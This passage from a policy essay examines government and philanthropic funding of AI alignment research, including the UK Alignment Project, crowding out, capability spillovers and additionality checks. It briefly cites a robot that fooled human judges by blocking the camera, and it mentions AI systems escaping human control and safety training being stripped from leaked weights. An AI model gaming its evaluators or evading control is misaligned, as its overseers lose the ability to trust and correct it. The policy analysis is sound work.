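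Britain set up the AI Security Institute partly to reduce this dependence. The institute studies what advanced AI can do and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. The Cabinet Office also promised support for AI verification, a new field concerned with checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems. In 2025, the European Commission's AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing dangerous capabilities.

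This is a stronger argument for testing models than for finding new ways to train them. Testing is also less likely to advance capabilities, since it mainly produces information about existing systems. But testing doesn't make a government fully independent. The institute began its latest tests after working with leading developers and the US government, and it can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access or the law requires it.

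### Trust and adoption

Governments also want people to use AI. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government described alignment research as "building public trust" in technologies that are changing public services and creating jobs. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced new security spending in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, arguing that the money would give investors confidence and "help drive adoption across businesses and public services".

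The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes a military version of the argument. It says that developers poorly understand how their most advanced systems work, which makes the systems hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by the defence research agency DARPA, but gives no budget. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out that the British grant programme followed a week later.

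Under the adoption argument, added usefulness is a benefit, whereas under the neglect argument it is a reason for companies to pay. An official who wanted more people to use chatbots would see RLHF as an ideal project, while one looking for neglected work would worry that, because RLHF is commercially valuable, the grant might replace private money. The first official would also count extra revenue and earlier releases as gains, although both appear as risks when a subsidy's effects are added up.

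Adoption can still justify public money. Customers have little reason to believe a company that vouches for its own product, so an independent test may create trust that the company could not create itself. This supports paying for honest tests, including those with bad results, but not for every improvement that makes AI more attractive.

Interpretability research could also promote adoption by removing a legal obstacle to deployment. Guest and colleagues point out that some jurisdictions were considering rules that would require AI decisions to be explainable. Better interpretability could help developers meet such rules.

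### The UK Alignment Project

Britain's main grant programme for alignment, *The Alignment Project*, illustrates these reasons. In its official notice, the UK government described the programme as a £15 million fund and warned that current methods of training and controlling AI are probably insufficient for future systems. The fund opened on 30 July 2025 to universities, nonprofits and companies anywhere in the world. Most grants were to be between £50,000 and £1 million, and Tech.eu reported that Amazon's cloud business would provide £5 million in computing credits.

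By February 2026 new partners had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the AI Security Institute reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications. The average award works out at roughly £450,000.

Much of the money comes from private sources. The other funders include several philanthropic groups and the AI companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Canadian and Australian governments. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

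The programme's future is uncertain. On its page *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute told researchers to expect applications to reopen in summer 2026. It later wrote on the main page for *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. If most safety research needs permanent support, as the economic models suggest, stopping such a programme matters more for safety than it would for clean energy.

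### Other programmes and their size

The Treasury's October 2026 package included another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, to pay for testing, research and technical standards. It also included £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests directly in British AI companies. The government is therefore paying for both safety and capability, and in its documents it presents the two as parts of one plan.

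Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that seeks mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification, which uses proofs to check that a system meets a specification, and lists the programme as open for funding.

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation and philanthropic funders launched a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Its first awards, later that year, came to $10.9 million. In 2024, Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for a national AI safety institute, in a package that also provided C$2 billion for AI computing. Singapore started a S$50 million research centre for trustworthy technology in 2022 and made it the country's AI safety institute two years later.

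| Programme | Money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million, including company and philanthropic money | 60 research projects |
| UK AI Security Institute | An extra £120 million, announced in October 2026 | Testing, research and standards |
| UK Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mathematical guarantees of safety |
| US Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million, including philanthropic money | Mostly university research |
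| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Research and testing |
| Singapore's AI safety institute | S$50 million at the start of the research centre | Research on trustworthy technology |
| EU AI Office contracts | About €9 million | Help with assessing dangerous capabilities |

The sums cover different periods and activities, so they can't be added up, but all are small compared with the amounts in Jones's model. One per cent of British GDP would be about £30 billion a year, more than a thousand times the Alignment Project's total funding. Small programmes will probably also have small side effects, although RLHF, which had large ones, came from a small team.

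### The safety that customers pay for

In Tsoy's model of an AI supplier and the firms that build products on its language model, crowding out can happen even when a subsidy leads the company that receives it to do more safety work.

The supplier suffers no direct loss when a firm's product gives toxic answers or bad advice. It still has a reason to prevent these errors, because a safer model saves its customers money and they will pay a higher fee for it. Both the supplier and the firms can collect examples for safety training. A firm's total protection is

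k + n<sup>ρ</sup>

where k is the number of examples it collects and n is the number the supplier collects. The number ρ (rho) is between 0 and 1, because the supplier's general examples fit each firm's product less well than the firm's own.

The cost of accidents to a firm falls as its protection rises, in proportion to b divided by protection to the power β. Here b measures how costly accidents are and β how quickly training prevents them. Each firm adds examples until another one would cost more than it saves, which gives a target of

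(β · b · A / λ)<sup>1/(1 + β)</sup>

where A is the effect of a firm's costs on its profits and λ (lambda) is the price of an example. If the supplier provides less than the target, each firm makes up the difference. If the supplier provides more, the firms add nothing.

The table applies these formulas to an invented case in which ρ is 0.5, β is 1 and the target is 100 units.

| Policy | Protection from the supplier | Protection each firm adds | Total |
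|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Supplier pays half price for examples | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Firms pay half price for examples | 15 | 126 | 141 |

Halving the supplier's price with a subsidy doubles what it provides, but each firm cuts its own work by as much as the supplier adds, so the total does not change. Halving the firms' price instead raises the total by 41%. The government then helps to pay for 126 units at each firm, but the firm would have bought 70 of them anyway and the supplier provides 15 fewer, so only about a third of the subsidised work adds to the total.

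The supplier's subsidy may have some value, because moving work to the supplier can save the industry money. One example from the supplier protects every customer, while each firm's own examples protect only that firm. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the supplier and recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

Fines are an alternative to subsidies. The target depends on b divided by λ, so doubling the cost of accidents has the same effect on it as halving the price of examples. In the invented case, either change raises total protection to 141. But fines reduce companies' profits and may slow the adoption of AI, while subsidies use public money.

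Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't give customers false legal advice, because it would lose business if the chatbot did, but it has little reason to pay for research that makes a future system less likely to escape human control. Crowding out is therefore most likely for ordinary product safety, and a grant for research on catastrophic risk is more likely to fund work that wouldn't otherwise be done. Developers also fund some of this research, so the likelihood varies by project.

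### How funders check that their money is needed

The AI Security Institute addresses additionality most directly in its Challenge Fund, which offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and nonprofits. On its *Grants* page, the institute asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". For the larger programme, in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), it asks applicants to justify why they need financial help and requires them to declare any money from other sources.

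These requirements may discourage applicants whose projects already have full funding. But anyone who wants a grant has a reason to claim the work depends on it, and a reviewer can rarely prove otherwise. The type of applicant may be more informative, since a university team without much compute is less likely than a developer with its own safety department to have done an expensive experiment without a grant.

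Companies can apply to the Alignment Project, but a business that has received more than £315,000 in certain small public subsidies over three financial years may be ineligible. This limit comes from British subsidy law, which protects competition, and it applies whether or not the work would have happened without a grant. It also makes it harder for one company to collect large sums.

For-profit applicants developing commercial alignment products may instead receive venture capital through the programme, where an investor supplies money in return for a share of the company. The investor hopes the product will find paying customers, but the more likely it is to find them, the weaker the argument that markets would neglect it. Investors may also press the company to develop whatever sells best, even if that does less for safety.

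OpenAI's £5.6 million donation adds to safety research only to the extent that OpenAI hasn't cut its own safety work or its other grants to pay for it. The programme's published documents don't show whether it has. If university researchers solve problems that companies' own staff would otherwise have worked on, the companies may also save money that they could spend on capabilities.

### Rules about what the money can buy

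The NSF's programme excluded one kind of research that advances both safety and capabilities, namely work that makes systems safer mainly by raising their scores on ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy on standard tasks. A proposal to make an image classifier safer just by making it more accurate would therefore not qualify.

This rule prevents a funder from paying for general progress under the name of safety, which is the problem *Safetywashing* describes. It does much less to prevent capability spillovers, because it concerns where the safety gain comes from, and a project can improve safety directly while also improving performance. RLHF might have passed, because training a model to refuse harmful requests does more than raise its accuracy, even though the same method produced a more attractive chatbot.

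The Alignment Project defines its scope by the problem a researcher wants to solve. Projects should help prevent AI systems from doing things that threaten collective security, or help developers design systems that don't attempt such things. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the AI Security Institute lists five tests for a first application:

- whether the research is relevant
- whether it is feasible
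- whether it is innovative
- whether others can act on the results
- whether the team can deliver it

None of the five criteria covers how much the research might advance AI capabilities. Applicants have to consider potential risks, but the guidance places this under technical and practical feasibility. Individual funders may add their own criteria.

At least one funded project could also advance AI capabilities. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose results should be easier to predict, which might help developers steer models towards safer behaviour. According to the AI Security Institute, they will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, any developer could use it to build stronger systems more cheaply. Reviewers would need to compare that capability gain with the safety benefit,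 which could still be larger.

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, has received money to develop "Scientist AI", a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The researchers train the checking component to have as little tendency as possible to act on its own goals. This project is closer to a new clean technology than to a filter on a dirty one, so a temporary subsidy might be enough. However, the design could also add risk if developers used its better reasoning in more dangerous systems.

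### Weighing risk reduction against usefulness

Guest and colleagues advise favouring research that reduces risk a lot relative to the usefulness it adds. Besides model organisms, they suggest research on systems that avoid seeking power, on honesty, and on detecting when a system behaves in unfamiliar ways. Even these categories are uncertain guides, since some honesty research only makes chatbots more accurate, and reviewers of the paper disagreed with some of the examples.

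They therefore want applicants to explain in detail why a project would reduce risk, and outside experts to look for faults in the explanation. This takes more work than using a list of approved topics, but it lets reviewers distinguish between projects on the same subject.

A strict ratio can also lead a funder to reject the better project. Suppose two projects cost the same, and each unit of added usefulness brings 0.3 units of risk. One project removes 2 units of risk and adds 1 unit of usefulness, while the other removes 10 and adds 8. The smaller project has the higher ratio, 2 against 1.25, but the larger one reduces net risk by 7.6 units and the smaller by 1.7. If each unit of usefulness instead brought 1.2 units of risk, the smaller project would be better, with a net reduction of 0.8 units against 0.4.

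The funder's choice depends on how dangerous added usefulness is, which nobody has measured well. Guest and colleagues don't propose a fixed cut-off. They expect a funder with more money to run out of projects with very high ratios and move on to ones with lower ratios. A total ban on useful work would also exclude much hands-on research of the kind Christiano defends.

Guest and colleagues warn that people who mainly want to advance capabilities may describe their work as alignment to get money or compute. The two kinds of research need similar skills and equipment, and honest experts can disagree about which one a project benefits more. Guest and colleagues think the danger is greatest when a large programme has a broad scope and vague definitions, and they worry about this in vaguely outlined proposals for a "Manhattan Project" or a "CERN" for AI safety.

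Vague definitions are common in this field. Smart and colleagues examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define "values", though the sample covers only one branch of alignment. They also quote a critic who thinks commercial incentives often turn alignment into "product development in disguise". A vague paper may still contain good research, but reviewers will struggle to apply a scope rule if applicants don't specify which behaviour they want to change or which danger that change would reduce.

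### Sharing findings and outside review

If research has produced a finding that helps both safety and capability, a funder can try to control who learns about it. Guest and colleagues suggest sometimes sharing such findings only with people who work on safeguards, but they think this will often be a bad idea because secrecy prevents other scientists from checking the work and building on it. Restricted sharing may also fail to separate the two uses, since the safety staff who most need a finding often work for companies that could use it to improve their products.

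The Alignment Project has no general rule of this kind. The AI Security Institute decides on publication limits case by case, depending on the funder and project, and mentions commercial or sensitive information as a possible concern. The Institute rewards applicants who plan to share their results with people who can use them. Grant recipients own their inventions but give the Alignment Project a worldwide, royalty-free licence that it can pass on to others. This could help developers adopt safety methods quickly but also spread any capability gains just as quickly.

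The small size of the field also limits outside review. The institute checks for conflicts of interest from the first stage, and the institute expert who helps a shortlisted team improve its proposal doesn't sit on the panel that assesses it, which reduces the risk of favouritism. But Transformer reported that Bengio and a member of OpenAI's board sat on the programme's advisory board, and LawZero has received funding from the programme while OpenAI has donated to it. Nothing in the published record suggests that either adviser influenced a grant, but a funder that wants a sceptical view of capability spillovers may have to look beyond the usual experts.

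### False security and bad principals

A project can pass every test for capability spillovers and still add risk by making AI look safer than it is. Guest and colleagues call this a false sense of security. In one experiment they cite, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so human judges thought it had succeeded. A method can also work well on current systems but fail on more capable ones. If officials take early success as proof that AI is under control, they may delay rules that later systems will need.

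Guest and colleagues apply this argument to Microsoft's Sydney chatbot. They think Microsoft could have prevented much of Sydney's strange behaviour with RLHF, but that the world may have been better off because it didn't. Sydney did little harm and made many people aware of alignment problems. If the chatbot had behaved better, the same weakness might have gone unnoticed until it appeared in a more dangerous system. The argument is plausible for harmless failures, but it doesn't justify leaving serious ones in place.

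One recommendation is that funders ask researchers which hazards a method addresses and whether they expect it to work on more capable systems. Governments could pay independent experts to assess companies' safety claims and publish the results. Outside auditors should examine high-risk systems before release, and developers should keep the ability to restrict or withdraw a system afterwards. A developer can do this if customers use the model through the developer's servers, but not after publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

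These precautions matter especially for a programme that aims to build public trust. If its managers judge success by how much people trust AI, they have a reason to publicise reassuring findings and play down worrying ones.

Alignment research can also help a "principal" with bad intentions, Guest and colleagues' term for the person or organisation whose wishes an AI system follows. A dictatorship might avoid using an unreliable AI system for surveillance or repression because the system could turn against the regime or cause an accident. Better alignment would remove that obstacle.

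A grant programme can do little about this by choosing different projects, because a method that makes AI obey a responsible developer may also work for a dictatorship. Guest and colleagues instead recommend the same kinds of licences and access controls as for the dangerous valley. They are especially concerned about theft and open release because people who have a model's weights can remove most of its safety training for a few hundred dollars.

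They also suggest that warnings about powerful AI can make people want to build it. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were founded partly because of concern about AI risk. Guest and colleagues expect further warnings to have a smaller effect, since AI's potential is already widely known, but they advise against emphasising military uses. Talk of national security tends to shift attention from whether a system is safe to which country builds it first. The American plan's emphasis on defence could have this effect, although military users also have good reasons to want reliable systems.

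### What the programmes have achieved so far

There appears to be no published evaluation of whether these programmes have reduced risk. It would be early to expect one for the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute announced the grants in February 2026 and recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, so many teams are probably still working.

Each team has to submit a final report on its findings. The AI Security Institute will then check whether the team delivered what it agreed to. This check can reveal a failed project, but a team could deliver all the papers and software it promised without any developer using them. Its work could also speed up AI training, and the team would not have to report this as a drawback.

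The institute could learn more about additionality from the 41 shortlisted teams it rejected. If a quarter of them did their projects anyway, a first estimate would be that three quarters of the funded work was additional. That estimate would probably be somewhat high, because the rejected teams may have had weaker proposals and found it harder to get money elsewhere. Comparing only teams that the reviewers scored almost equally would reduce this problem but leave a small sample.

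To measure spillovers, the institute could ask every team to report changes in general performance, training speed and cost alongside its safety results. A year or two later, it could ask developers which findings they had adopted, and whether they had used them to make an existing system safer, build a stronger one, or release something they had been holding back.
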